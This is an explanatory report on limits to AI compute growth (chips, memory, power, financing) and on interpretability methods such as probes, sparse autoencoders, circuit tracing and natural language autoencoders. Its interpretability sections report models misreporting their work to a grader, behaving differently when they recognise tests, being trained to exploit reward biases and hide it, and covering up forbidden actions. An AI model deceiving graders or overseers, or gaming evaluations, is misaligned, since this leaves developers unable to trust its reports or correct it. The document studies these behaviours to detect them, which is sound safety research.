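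The computing power of newly sold AI chips has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after growing roughly sixfold in 2023, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. The leading developers have outpaced this by taking a larger share of the total. OpenAI's computing power quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). They can't keep this up for long, because OpenAI and Anthropic together already used 15% to 20% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. If the two companies quadruple their computing power every year while the world total triples, they will have about 80% of it within five years. After that, they can grow only as fast as chip production.

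### Chips and memory

An AI processor has a logic die that does the arithmetic, stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and an advanced package that joins them. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used over 90% of the world's supply of both HBM and CoWoS, the main packaging method for AI chips, but only about 12% of its advanced logic dies. AI companies could in principle get more logic dies by outbidding phone and laptop makers, but other buyers had little HBM or CoWoS left to outbid them for.

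Packaging capacity has grown quickly. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC could package 13,000 to 16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 and 65,000 to 75,000 two years later. Memory now looks like the tighter constraint. Epoch AI estimates that memory's share of the cost of AI chip components rose from 52% in early 2024 to 63% in late 2025. *HBM prices set to double in 2027* (Han, 2026) reports that the price of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) could more than double that year because of demand for Nvidia's Rubin chips, the higher cost of making the next generation of HBM, and long-term contracts that tie up capacity.

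With memory at 63% of component costs, doubling its price would raise those costs by 63%. AI companies could probably afford this, since components cost about $52 billion in 2025 and the whole build-out cost hundreds of billions. But a higher price doesn't immediately produce more memory. Manufacturers have reportedly sold all their 2027 capacity (Han, 2026). Buyers usually get only 60% to 70% of what they want, according to the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn (Bao, 2026). In the same report, the chairman of SK Group, the parent of the memory maker SK Hynix, expects demand for AI chips to grow by 60% to 100% in 2027 and demand for memory by 50% to 60%.

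SK Hynix's chief executive, Kwak Noh-jung, expects the memory shortage to be worst in 2027 and to last until at least 2030, according to Roach (2026), in *SK Hynix says 2027 will be the 'worst year' for memory shortage*. The company has a reason to predict scarcity, because it wants customers to sign long contracts. It is also benefiting from the shortage, with record quarterly revenue of $78.3 billion, according to Ganglani (2026), in *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*. Still, buyers are paying deposits for future supply, so they seem to believe the forecast. *Beyond the Memory Cycle* (Howell, 2026) also raises the opposite risk, that manufacturers will end up with too much capacity. The shortage will probably limit how fast computing power can grow over the next few years but not in the long run, because companies can build more memory factories.

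### Twenty watts and a gigawatt

In November 2026 the AI data centre with the largest power capacity was Anthropic and Amazon's site in New Carlisle, Indiana, whose computing equipment can draw about 1,037 megawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). The city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, so New Carlisle can draw as much power as about 52 million brains.

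A data centre that uses 52 million times as much power as a brain also does far more arithmetic, so the gap in efficiency is much smaller. Colossus 2, in Memphis, has somewhat less power than New Carlisle but has overtaken it in computing capacity. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) puts it at 946 megawatts and the equivalent of 1.1 million H100 chips. At full speed that is about 2.2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s, or 2.3 × 10¹² per watt. If a brain performs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, Carlsmith's central estimate, it gets 5 × 10¹³ per watt and is about 20 times as efficient as the data centre. Carlsmith's range is wide enough that the brain could be about 2,000 times as efficient at the top of it, or the data centre about five times as efficient at the bottom.

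The gap in energy used for learning is much larger. A brain uses about 3,500 kilowatt-hours in 20 years. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B for 72 days on a cluster with a capacity of 27 megawatts, according to Epoch AI's 2024 forecast *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* That comes to at most 47 million kilowatt-hours, or 13,000 times the brain's total. At ten cents per kilowatt-hour, though, the electricity would have cost under $5 million, which is very little for a project of that size.

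The main problem is therefore getting enough electricity to one place quickly, rather than its price. Even aluminium smelters, which are among the factories that use the most energy, rarely need much more than one gigawatt. American power stations produced an average of 477 gigawatts in 2023, and AI worldwide now uses tens of gigawatts, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. But the most recent American power stations of more than three gigawatts took about five years to build, while companies build the largest data centres in under two.

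Developers have found ways around the delay. Some rent from companies that already own a site with permits and a large grid connection. xAI installed gas turbines for Colossus 2 just across the state border in Mississippi to get power quickly, possibly because it expected faster approval there. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that by 2030 the power infrastructure for a training run would cost about 40% as much as the chips. It also estimated that a developer could add a large new power supply within three to five years. A company that can pay for the chips can probably pay for the power too, if it plans far enough ahead. So far, the power capacity of the largest site has doubled every ten months.

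### Why can't developers simply train for longer?

Adding chips speeds up training only up to a point. Each training step has to finish before the next can start, and the chips have to exchange results during each step, which adds delay. Developers can give the extra chips more to do by processing more tokens in each step. But beyond a certain number, the extra tokens mostly lead to the same corrections, so the model learns little more per step.

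For example, a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP at 20 tokens per parameter would train a model with 41 trillion parameters on 820 trillion tokens. If each step used 100 million tokens, the run would need 8.2 million sequential steps. Finishing in nine months would allow 2.9 seconds per step. A run with a hundred times the compute would need ten times as many steps, leaving 0.29 seconds for each, even though the data would have to pass through a larger model. Epoch AI forecast that this would limit runs to between 3 × 10³⁰ and 10³² FLOP with ordinary arrangements of chips. The lower figure is about 3,000 times the estimate for GPT-6 Astra.

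Developers could also let each run take longer, and they have done so. The time spent training frontier language models has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, Epoch AI finds, and longer runs account for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. But a long run has a hidden cost. To finish by a given date, it has to start earlier, with older chips and less efficient algorithms. If chips and algorithms together improve r-fold a year, a run of T years delivers effective compute in proportion to

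T × r^(−T)

The best length for a training run is 1/ln r years, where r is the factor by which the technology improves each year. Epoch AI's estimates put r at 3 × 1.35, or 4.05, which gives a best length of 8.6 months. A longer run would produce a worse model than a run that started later with better technology.

On the current trend, run lengths will reach this limit around May 2027, though the estimate ranges from August 2025 to September 2029. Growth in training compute would then slow from fivefold to about 3.6-fold a year, unless developers added chips faster. OpenAI may be further from the limit than the trend implies, since Astra's training may have taken only about two months.

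### How the 2024 forecast has held up

Epoch AI's 2024 forecast asked how large a training run would be technically possible by 2030. It estimated each limit separately.

| Constraint | Largest possible run by 2030 (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Power at a single campus | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power across several regions | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chip production | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Training data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
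| Delay within the cluster | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

Epoch AI concluded that a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, 10,000 times the compute used for GPT-4, would probably be feasible. The run would need about six gigawatts of power. Epoch AI expected power to become the limiting factor first, followed by chip production.

So far, the largest training runs have kept to this path. Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, took about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. Fourfold yearly growth from there gives 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP by September 2026, when OpenAI released Astra, and estimates put Astra's training compute at nearly 10²⁷ FLOP. To reach 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2030, the largest run would have to grow about 3.4-fold a year.

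Data-centre construction is further ahead. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the performance of the leading systems had doubled every nine months. Since August 2024 the record for a single site has doubled every seven months, according to Epoch AI. At 40% of its peak speed, Colossus 2 could perform about 2 × 10²⁸ operations in nine months, twenty times the estimate for Astra. Meta's planned Hyperion site, with the equivalent of 3.7 million H100s by January 2028, could perform 7 × 10²⁸, a third of the total for the forecast run, three years before that run is expected.

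In practice, companies don't reserve a whole site of that size for one model for nine months. SpaceXAI, Anthropic and Cursor all use Colossus 2, and developers need chips to train models, test ideas and serve customers. The forecast also seems to have been wrong about which shortage would come first. By 2026, companies had secured a gigawatt of power for each of the largest sites, while memory makers had already sold all their supply for 2027.

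The forecast largely set aside whether anyone would pay for the growth. Epoch AI's later report, *AI in 2030*, also finds that growth can continue to the end of the decade, but lists a change in investor sentiment among the most credible reasons for a slowdown.

### Who pays for the next trillion?

Total capital spending on AI will approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, or almost 1% of world economic output. Epoch AI calculated in June that Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle were on course to spend more on capital projects in the third quarter than their operations brought in. Once the leading developers have used up the existing supply of chips, quadrupling compute every year would require spending to more than double annually, even as chips become cheaper. Doubling every year from $1 trillion in 2027 would bring spending to $8 trillion in 2030, about 8% of today's world output.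 Epoch AI considers such growth feasible only if AI begins to speed up the economy dramatically.

Borrowing can fill the gap for a while. Anthropic announced a $50 billion build-out when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind it. Investors agreed to lend $34.5 billion to a separate company that buys chips from Broadcom and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's lease payments repay the loans. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom covers most of the losses on $30 billion of the debt. The remaining $4.5 billion is unprotected and carries 8.5% interest, compared with 5.75% on most of the protected debt. Google similarly backs loans for the data centres.

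Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit. That seems right for 2026 and 2027, since lenders accepted some of the risk without a guarantee. But the arrangement relies on suppliers guaranteeing their own customer's payments. A fall in demand for AI would reduce Anthropic's revenue, the resale value of the chips and Broadcom's own sales at the same time. The news site The Information, however, describes capital as the primary bottleneck. It cites an estimate by Nvidia's Jensen Huang that a gigawatt of capacity can cost $50 billion, and a projection by the consultancy McKinsey that implies investment of nearly $7 trillion by 2030.

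AI shares fell sharply in early November 2026. Reuters, in *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year*, attributed the fall partly to worries about financing and the returns on AI spending. Anthropic had just reported an operating loss of $567 million for the third quarter, after a profit in the second. It blamed the loss mainly on expensive short-term computing contracts, Fortune reported in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) had described the underlying problem in April, which is that AI companies must often buy capacity before they know how much demand there will be. They risk shrinking their margins if they buy too much and losing customers if they buy too little.

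But Anthropic's loss was small beside its quarterly revenue of $17 billion, which was twelve times as much as a year earlier. That revenue also far exceeded the nearly $10 billion it spent on compute and infrastructure in the same quarter. Losing money by renting chips at short notice to meet demand is also different from losing it because chips sit idle.

Revenue can't keep growing twelvefold a year, however, so growth in spending will eventually have to slow too. *Slowdown After 2028* argues that training compute will then grow three to four times more slowly than it does now, so that progress like that of the six years after ChatGPT's release would take another 20 to 25 years. If spending is flat, the compute that a yearly budget buys grows only as hardware gets cheaper. If compute per dollar grows 1.5-fold a year, the fourfold gain that developers had been making every year takes 3.4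 years. If it grows only 1.35-fold a year, the same gain takes 4.6 years.

This would slow the growth of compute but not stop it, because even if companies spent the same amount each year, they would keep adding chips to the ones they had. On these figures, fourfold growth in compute looks affordable for another year or two but very hard to sustain to 2030 without an economic boom. A developer who needs ten times Astra's training compute can expect to get it, but one who needs ten thousand times as much probably has to get most of the gain from better algorithms.

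### Do better algorithms need more chips?

Algorithmic progress reduces how much computation developers have to buy. Suppose human-level AI would take 10³⁰ FLOP to train with today's methods, a thousand times the estimate for Astra. If efficiency improves threefold a year, a run the size of Astra's would be enough after just over six years, even with no growth in hardware. It would take ten years if efficiency doubled each year, and a little under four if it improved sixfold.

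The same progress makes existing abilities cheaper. Genewein and colleagues estimate that better hardware and algorithms cut the computing cost of a fixed AI task at least fourfold each year. At that rate, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years. These estimates are most reliable for tasks AI can already do, because researchers measure efficiency by how much less compute it takes to match an earlier result. They can't measure it for an ability that no model has yet, such as a dependable way to learn on the job.

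Gains in efficiency may also depend on hardware, because researchers find better methods largely by experiment. Epoch AI estimates that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than to the final training runs of its models. Khatri and colleagues found that small tests of reinforcement learning aren't always a substitute for large ones, so a laboratory that has the hardware only for short runs may choose the wrong method.

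If so, the three growth factors aren't independent, and multiplying them as if they were is misleading when spending slows. Suppose the budget is flat, so physical compute grows only 1.35-fold a year as chips get cheaper, down from fourfold. If algorithms still improve threefold a year, effective compute grows about fourfold. If algorithmic progress instead slows in proportion to the growth of compute (on a logarithmic scale), algorithms improve only 1.27-fold a year, and effective compute grows just 1.7-fold.

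The second case is probably too pessimistic. Some improvements need few chips because they come from mathematics or from careful thought about why a model fails. AI systems could also take over more of the research, and Genewein and colleagues think the resulting feedback could accelerate progress. But automated researchers need chips to run on as well as for their experiments. Adding many more researchers, human or artificial, would help less if they all had to wait for the same cluster.

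## How far can researchers read a trained network?

Training a large model produces as many as a trillion numbers, called parameters, that nobody chose. Interpretability researchers try to work out what they do. A developer can look up every parameter, record every intermediate result and repeat any calculation exactly. Jonas and Kording had the same access to their simulated microprocessor and still couldn't explain it. Researchers still lack a description that a person can follow and that also predicts what the model will do with inputs nobody has tried.

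### More features than units

When a network processes an input, each unit produces a number called its activation. If one unit responded only to cities and another only to insults, researchers could label each unit and use the labels to tell what the network was doing. This partly worked for early image-recognition networks. *The Urgency of Interpretability* (Amodei, 2025) describes a unit that detected cars partly based on whether wheel-detecting units were active just below.

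Most units in language models are much harder to label. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic described a unit in a small model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has units by representing each feature as a pattern of activations across many units.

Two units are enough to show how this works. Suppose they have to record three features, with these patterns:

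A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87), C = (−0.5, −0.87)

A later unit tests for a feature by multiplying each of the two activations by the matching number in that feature's pattern and adding the results. When only A is present, the test gives 1 for A and −0.5 for both B and C. The later units replace negative values with zero, so only the unit for A responds. The same happens for B and C when either is present alone. Two units can represent three features this way, but someone who watched only the first unit would see it respond to all three.

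The drawback is that features can interfere with each other. If A and B are present together, their patterns add up to (0.5, 0.87), and both tests give 0.5, half what they should. If all three are present, the patterns cancel out and the information is lost. Superposition therefore works only when few features are present at once. This is normal in language, since most sentences have nothing to do with most subjects.

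Larger networks can keep many more features apart. In a layer of n units, two random patterns typically overlap by about 1/√n, and k active features together disturb a test for any one feature by about √(k/n). *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) found on the order of a hundred active features at each token. In a layer of 10,000 units, that many would cause a disturbance of about 0.1, against a signal of 1, so the layer could keep far more than 10,000 features apart. Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic showed in 2022 that when each feature is rare, small networks learn to store more features than they have units, which is called superposition. Superposition in large models remains a well-supported hypothesis.

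### Probes

A probe tests whether a network's activity contains a particular piece of information. To build one for harmful requests, researchers might run a model on 500 harmful and 500 harmless prompts and record the vector h at one layer. They then fit weights w and a constant b so that

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

is close to 1 for the harmful prompts and close to 0 for the others. The model's own parameters don't change. Superposition is no great obstacle here, because w can pick out a pattern spread over thousands of units.

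A probe that succeeds on new prompts shows that the information is present in a simple form, but not that the model uses it. For example, a model's activity might reveal whether a question uses British spelling even if the spelling has no effect on the answer. The probe may also measure the wrong thing, such as length if the harmful examples happen to be shorter than the harmless ones. Researchers also need labelled examples, which are scarce for the problems that worry them most. Nobody has a large collection of real cases in which a model deceived its users on its own initiative.

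### Changing the activity

To find out whether a model uses some information, researchers change its activity while it runs. They can suppress a pattern, swap it for another, or add one:

h → h + αv

Here v is the pattern and α sets its strength. Amodei describes "Golden Gate Claude", a version of a Claude model in which Anthropic amplified the pattern for the Golden Gate Bridge. The model brought up the bridge even in unrelated conversations.

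The same technique can test what a model reports about its internal states. In an ordinary conversation, nobody could tell an accurate report from a plausible invention. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, injected patterns for known concepts into models' activity and measured how this affected the models' reports. In some situations, the models noticed an injected concept and named it correctly.

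Unlike a probe, an intervention can show that a pattern can affect the output. But a large change to the pattern may create activity that never occurs in normal use. Suppressing a pattern may have no visible effect because the model reaches the same answer in another way. Researchers also have to know which pattern to change before they intervene.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder finds patterns without labelled examples. It is a small network that learns to rewrite each recorded vector x as a combination of a few patterns from a long list:

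x̂ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ

Each d is a pattern of length 1, and each f is the strength of that pattern, which can't be negative. Training adjusts the patterns and the rule for choosing their strengths to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, which pushes most of the strengths to zero, and λ sets the balance between the two.

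In the two-unit example, feature B produces the activations (−0.5, 0.87). An autoencoder that treated the units separately could reproduce this with strengths of 0.5 and 0.87, or 1.37 in total. One that had learned B's pattern would need a single strength of 1. With λ = 0.1, the penalties are 0.137 and 0.1, so training favours the pattern that matches the feature. The penalty also makes the strength slightly too low. The sum of error and penalty is smallest at a strength of 0.95 instead of 1, because the reduction in penalty outweighs the extra error.

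Researchers, or another AI model, then label each pattern by looking at the passages that activate it most. Amodei says Anthropic found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet with this method. But he thinks even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts, in which case those features were at most about 3% of the total.

The autoencoder can leave out important information. In 2024, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI replaced some of GPT-4's activity with the reconstruction from an autoencoder with 16 million features. GPT-4's loss rose to that of a model trained with about a tenth as much compute. An explanation built only from those features would therefore describe a noticeably weaker model.

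Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested whether autoencoders help detect harmful intent in prompts, and published the results in March 2025 as *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks*. The test included kinds of prompt that were missing from the training examples, such as attempts to trick a model into ignoring its safety rules. An ordinary probe was almost perfect. Probes limited to a few autoencoder features did worse. With around 20 features, they fitted the training examples but still fell clearly short on the new kinds of prompt. Training the autoencoders on conversations closed only about half the gap, and the team gave research on autoencoders a lower priority.

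A good list of features should include a concept like harmful intent, so this result was a serious disappointment. The comparison favoured probes, though, because the team had labelled examples of what it was looking for. The main attraction of an autoencoder is that it might reveal something nobody thought to label, and testing that requires a problem the investigators don't know about in advance.

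### Circuit tracing

A list of features shows what information a model has at a given point, but not how the model gets from a question to an answer. Researchers use circuit tracing to try to recover those steps. Ameisen and colleagues trained a readable stand-in for the blocks of units that process each token separately. It uses sparse features to predict each block's output, rather than to reproduce the activity at one place. The training objective again combines reconstruction error with a sparsity penalty, but the penalty levels off as a feature gets stronger, so it depends more on how many features are active than on their strength.

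The researchers then run the stand-in on one prompt and calculate how much each active feature contributes to later ones:

contribution = strength of the source feature × weight of the connection

Suppose a "Texas" feature has a strength of 3 and a connection of weight 0.5 to a feature for saying "Austin". It then adds 1.5 to the "Austin" feature's input. If a "capital" feature adds another 0.8 and nothing else contributes, the total input is 2.3. Drawing these contributions as arrows produces an attribution graph. Even a short prompt can have millions of arrows, so researchers remove the least important features. Cutting the number of features by a factor of ten typically reduces the behaviour explained by 20%. The remaining graph often still has hundreds of features and tens of thousands of connections, so researchers simplify it further by grouping similar features by hand.

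The stand-in is far from a perfect copy. For an 18-layer test model, the largest version of the stand-in chose the same next token as the original on 50% of the test prompts. These prompts were harder than average, because the researchers kept only those where the original was right but less than 80% confident. To study a particular prompt, the researchers add correction terms that make the two outputs match exactly, but these terms are themselves unexplained.

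Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, using a stand-in with 30 million features. Given the words "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model answered "Austin". The graph showed "Dallas" activating "Texas", and "Texas" and "capital" together activating "say Austin". It also showed a more direct route from "Dallas" to "Austin" operating in parallel. To check that the original model worked this way too, the researchers suppressed its Texas features and activated California features taken from a similar prompt about Oakland. The model then answered "Sacramento".

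The researchers also found that the model sometimes plans a rhyme. After a line of verse ending in "grab it", features for "rabbit" and "habit" became active before the model began the next line, which it ended with "rabbit". Changing those features changed the ending and how the model led up to it. They found such planned words in only about half the poems they examined, perhaps because their features missed some of the plans.

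These experiments are good evidence that the steps exist, but they show little about how much of the model's behaviour the method can explain. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the method gave "satisfying insight" on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even then they uncovered only a small part of the mechanism. The prompts were mostly short, and Claude 3.5 Haiku was a lightweight model from 2024. Each attribution graph explains a single output token, whereas a reasoning model may write tens of thousands of tokens before it answers.

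The original method also took the attention weights as given, so it could trace information moving from "Dallas" to the end of the sentence but couldn't explain why the model attended to that word. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) extended the graphs to explain the attention weights. Neuronpedia, a website that hosts interpretability tools, reports that several groups have re-implemented attribution graphs. The public software supports open models with one to four billion parameters.

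### Activity turned into words

Two methods from 2026 skip the labelling of features and produce words directly. The Jacobian lens, which Anthropic introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), estimates which words a pattern of activity would make a model more likely to say, now or later. For each layer, the researchers calculate how a slight change in the vector h would alter the final vectors from which the model chooses its words, and average the result over a thousand prompts:

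J = average of ∂h(final) / ∂h(layer)

Multiplying a layer's activity by J and then applying the model's usual last step gives a ranked list of words. The averaging removes effects specific to one prompt and leaves the words that the activity generally promotes.

When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply, it only counted. The lens showed "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer, as well as words about thought and consciousness. In a model that Anthropic had deliberately trained to write malicious code, the lens showed "secretly" and "trick". Suppressing the patterns that the lens identifies left models able to write fluently but made it much harder for them to do complex reasoning without writing it out. This suggests that the patterns play a part in that reasoning.

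The lens reads only concepts that fit in a single token, and its output is mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, found that some token positions contribute very noisy measurements to the average. Their preliminary improved version sorts activity into groups and largely ignores those that give poor readings. In their tests, it revealed intermediate reasoning steps more reliably.

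Natural language autoencoders produce whole paragraphs. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, start with two copies of the model under study. One copy receives a vector from inside the model and writes a description of it. The other copy, cut off at the layer where the vector came from, sees only the description and tries to rebuild the vector. Reinforcement learning rewards the first copy when the second comes close. The researchers measure success as

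1 − (reconstruction error / total variance)

A score of 0 is no better than always guessing the average vector, and a score of 1 is perfect. The systems scored between 0.6 and 0.8. The reward does not require the description to be true, or even readable. To keep it readable, the researchers first train both copies on ordinary summaries of text.

The descriptions have already helped solve real problems. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. Well before one such answer began, the descriptions presented the user as a native Russian speaker. This led the researchers to faulty training examples in which the prompt had been translated into English but the answer had not. In another case, Claude Mythos Preview was told not to use macros, a kind of programming shortcut, but it used one and added a line to its code stating that it hadn't.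 The description of its activity presented this line as a way to mislead a grader, although the model's written output never mentioned a grader.

The method can also suggest that a model recognises a test even when the model doesn't say so. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test gives developers false reassurance. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined 16 evaluations of Opus 4.6 and found signs of recognition in more than 5% of the transcripts on 10 of them. On seven of those 10, the model never mentioned a test. The rate in ordinary coding sessions was 4%, but that was two sessions out of 50, and both were about designing evaluations. The more convincing evidence is that the rate generally fell when the researchers made the test prompts more realistic, and that it rose when they strengthened the relevant patterns inside the model and fell when they weakened them.

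The descriptions also include made-up details. For a passage about Korean history, one named a historical source that the passage didn't mention. The copy that writes the descriptions is a full language model, so it may infer things that weren't in the activity. Broad themes are more reliable than details, and claims that recur across neighbouring tokens are more reliable than those that don't. Researchers can check claims about the text against the text, but they can't check claims about the model's reasoning that way. They can partly test those claims by rewriting a description and feeding the change back into the model. When the researchers replaced "rabbit" with "mouse" in the rhyming example, the model changed its rhyme about half the time.

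Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also ran a kind of test that Google DeepMind's comparison left out, in which the investigator doesn't know what is wrong with the model. Anthropic had trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku on documents about a fictional study of 52 biases in the systems that reward language models. It then trained the model to exploit 47 of these biases, for example by adding chocolate to recipes, and to conceal that it was doing so. An AI agent had to discover why the model behaved oddly. Agents with natural language autoencoders could do this without seeing the training data. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help, even when agents had access to the data. They revealed a feature for chocolate in recipes but not the idea that connected the biases.

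This is probably the strongest result of the year for reading a model's activity, and it weakens the best defence of sparse autoencoders. But the conditions were favourable. The researchers read a layer just before the model's midpoint because earlier work had located the relevant feature there. When they read a layer two-thirds of the way through, the descriptions mentioned individual biases but not their common cause. The tool also didn't help the agents find significantly more of the odd behaviours.

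### What it costs to read a model

Reading a network thoroughly can take a lot of compute and storage. Google DeepMind reported in 2024 that training Gemma Scope, its public collection of sparse autoencoders for the small Gemma 2 models, took about 15% of the compute used to train the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model. It also reported storing about 20 pebibytes (22 million gigabytes) of the models' internal activity.

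The storage is so large because many long vectors are recorded for each token. One vector in the 9-billion-parameter model has 3,584 numbers, or about 14 kilobytes at four bytes each. Recording three vectors in each of the model's 42 layers takes about 1.8 megabytes per token. For 8 billion tokens, that comes to about 14 million gigabytes, although the text itself would fit on a phone.

The storage needed for a model's activity grows more slowly than the model itself. Storage per token is proportional to the number of layers times the width of the vectors, while the number of parameters is proportional to the number of layers times the width squared. If depth and width increase by the same factor and the model becomes 100 times larger, storage per token grows only about 22-fold.

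The number of features is a bigger worry. Going from 30 million features to a billion makes an autoencoder about 33 times larger, so training it takes about 33 times as much computation per token. Rare features also need more text, because a concept that turns up once in a billion tokens would appear only eight times in 8 billion. If the amount of text also had to grow 33-fold, training would take about 1,100 times as much computation. For vectors of 8,000 numbers, the billion-feature autoencoder would have 16 trillion parameters, probably more than the model it was meant to explain. Someone who spent ten seconds on each feature's label would need 317 years to read them all, so people would have to rely on other AI systems to search the list.

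Once a tool is built, the computation needed to use it differs enormously between methods. The table gives rough figures for a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token and has 100 layers, vectors of 8,000 numbers and a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens. Running the model itself takes about 2 × 10¹¹ operations per token.

| Tool | Operations per token read | Compared with running the model |
|---|---|---|
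| Probe, one layer | 1.6 × 10⁴ | less than a ten-millionth |
| Jacobian lens, one layer | 3.3 × 10⁹ | 2% |
| Sparse autoencoder with a million features, one layer | 1.6 × 10¹⁰ | 8% |
| The same on all 100 layers | 1.6 × 10¹² | 8 times |
| Natural language autoencoder, one layer | 10¹⁴ | 500 times |

A company could run probes on every token it serves, but natural language autoencoders take much more compute because they generate about 500 tokens for each token they describe. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to run them on every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens, so investigators have to choose which parts to read. Training an autoencoder is more manageable. For an open model with 27 billion parameters, the reinforcement learning took 1.5 days on 16 H100 chips.

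### Full understanding or useful tools?

Much of the field long tried to reverse engineer networks completely, explaining all of their parts and how they interact. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced that Google DeepMind's interpretability team had given up that focus. The team now chooses problems that bear directly on whether advanced AI goes well, measures progress on practical tasks that stand in for those problems, and urges other researchers to do the same. This approach makes failure easier to notice. A team can reduce an autoencoder's reconstruction error for years without helping anyone detect a harmful prompt, but comparing the autoencoder with a simple probe on that task shows at once whether it works better.

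In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda cited Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5 as an influential example of the approach. The model sometimes wrote that a scenario looked like a test. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the internal patterns associated with this recognition, the model misbehaved somewhat more often. The researchers learned something important about the test results without fully understanding the network.

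The case for full reverse engineering is that partial tools can reveal a problem but can't rule one out. If a probe for deception finds nothing, the model may be honest, or the probe may target the wrong pattern. Practical tasks also cover only problems that someone has thought to pose. A complete account of a model could in principle show that it has no hidden goal, but no published work comes close to such an account for a large model. Some researchers would rather design networks to be readable from the start, and others doubt that trust requires this much understanding.

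In a 2025 essay, Amodei set a target between these two aims. Anthropic's goal was that "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He was willing to bet strongly on a dependable "MRI for AI" only over a longer timescale of five to ten years.

Anthropic's team has since moved closer to Nanda's position. Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 3, 2026) says the team now concentrates on work likely to improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, alongside basic research on how models think and generalise. One reason is that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so people learn less from reading its output. Another is the need to find out why AI systems, including Claude, have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. According to Sina's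 *深度解读｜Anthropic可解释性研究转向* (2026), a Chinese account of the update, Anthropic considers its methods for monitoring internal activity too unreliable to be a main safeguard, but useful for catching problems that other monitoring misses.

Some researchers remain more optimistic about full understanding. Nick Cammarata, a former OpenAI researcher now at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in a 26,000-word blog post in 2026 that neural networks may be easier to read than most of the field assumes. Other researchers responded with both praise and scepticism. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work during talks about buying or partnering with Goodfire.

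Researchers seem unlikely to meet Amodei's target for 2027. Progress towards it is also hard to measure, because nobody knows how many problems a model has. Researchers can plant a problem and count how often their tools find it, as Anthropic did with the reward biases, but this only tests for the kinds of problems people have already thought of.

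## Can capable systems be built to be interpretable from the start?

Probes, autoencoders and circuit tracing are used to explain networks that developers trained only to perform well. Developers can instead restrict a model's form or its training so that people can follow how it works. Statisticians have long done this for problems with a few well-defined inputs, but it is much harder for a system that has to write, reason and act in any subject.

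### The case against explaining afterwards

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that courts, hospitals and similar organisations should use models that are interpretable in themselves. An explanation added later is usually a second, simpler model that imitates the first. If it imitated the original perfectly, it could replace it. If it agrees with the original only 90% of the time, it misrepresents one decision in ten, and nobody knows which ones.

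An explanation can also predict a model's output well and still give the wrong reasons. Suppose a model predicts re-arrest from age and criminal record, which are both correlated with race. A second model, built to explain the first, could use race to imitate it fairly well, and would wrongly suggest that the first uses race too. Rudin thinks journalists may have made this mistake about COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use to estimate the risk of re-arrest.

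COMPAS needs more than 130 inputs. If clerks enter 1% of them wrongly, 73% of forms contain at least one error (1 − 0.99¹³⁰). On data from Broward County, Florida, a model with only three rules was about as accurate. It predicts an arrest within two years if the person is a man aged 18 to 20, is 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or has more than three prior offences. A learning program chose these rules by minimising

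share of wrong predictions + λ × number of rules

With λ = 0.01, an extra rule has to correct at least 1% of the predictions to earn its place.

### A risk score that anyone can check

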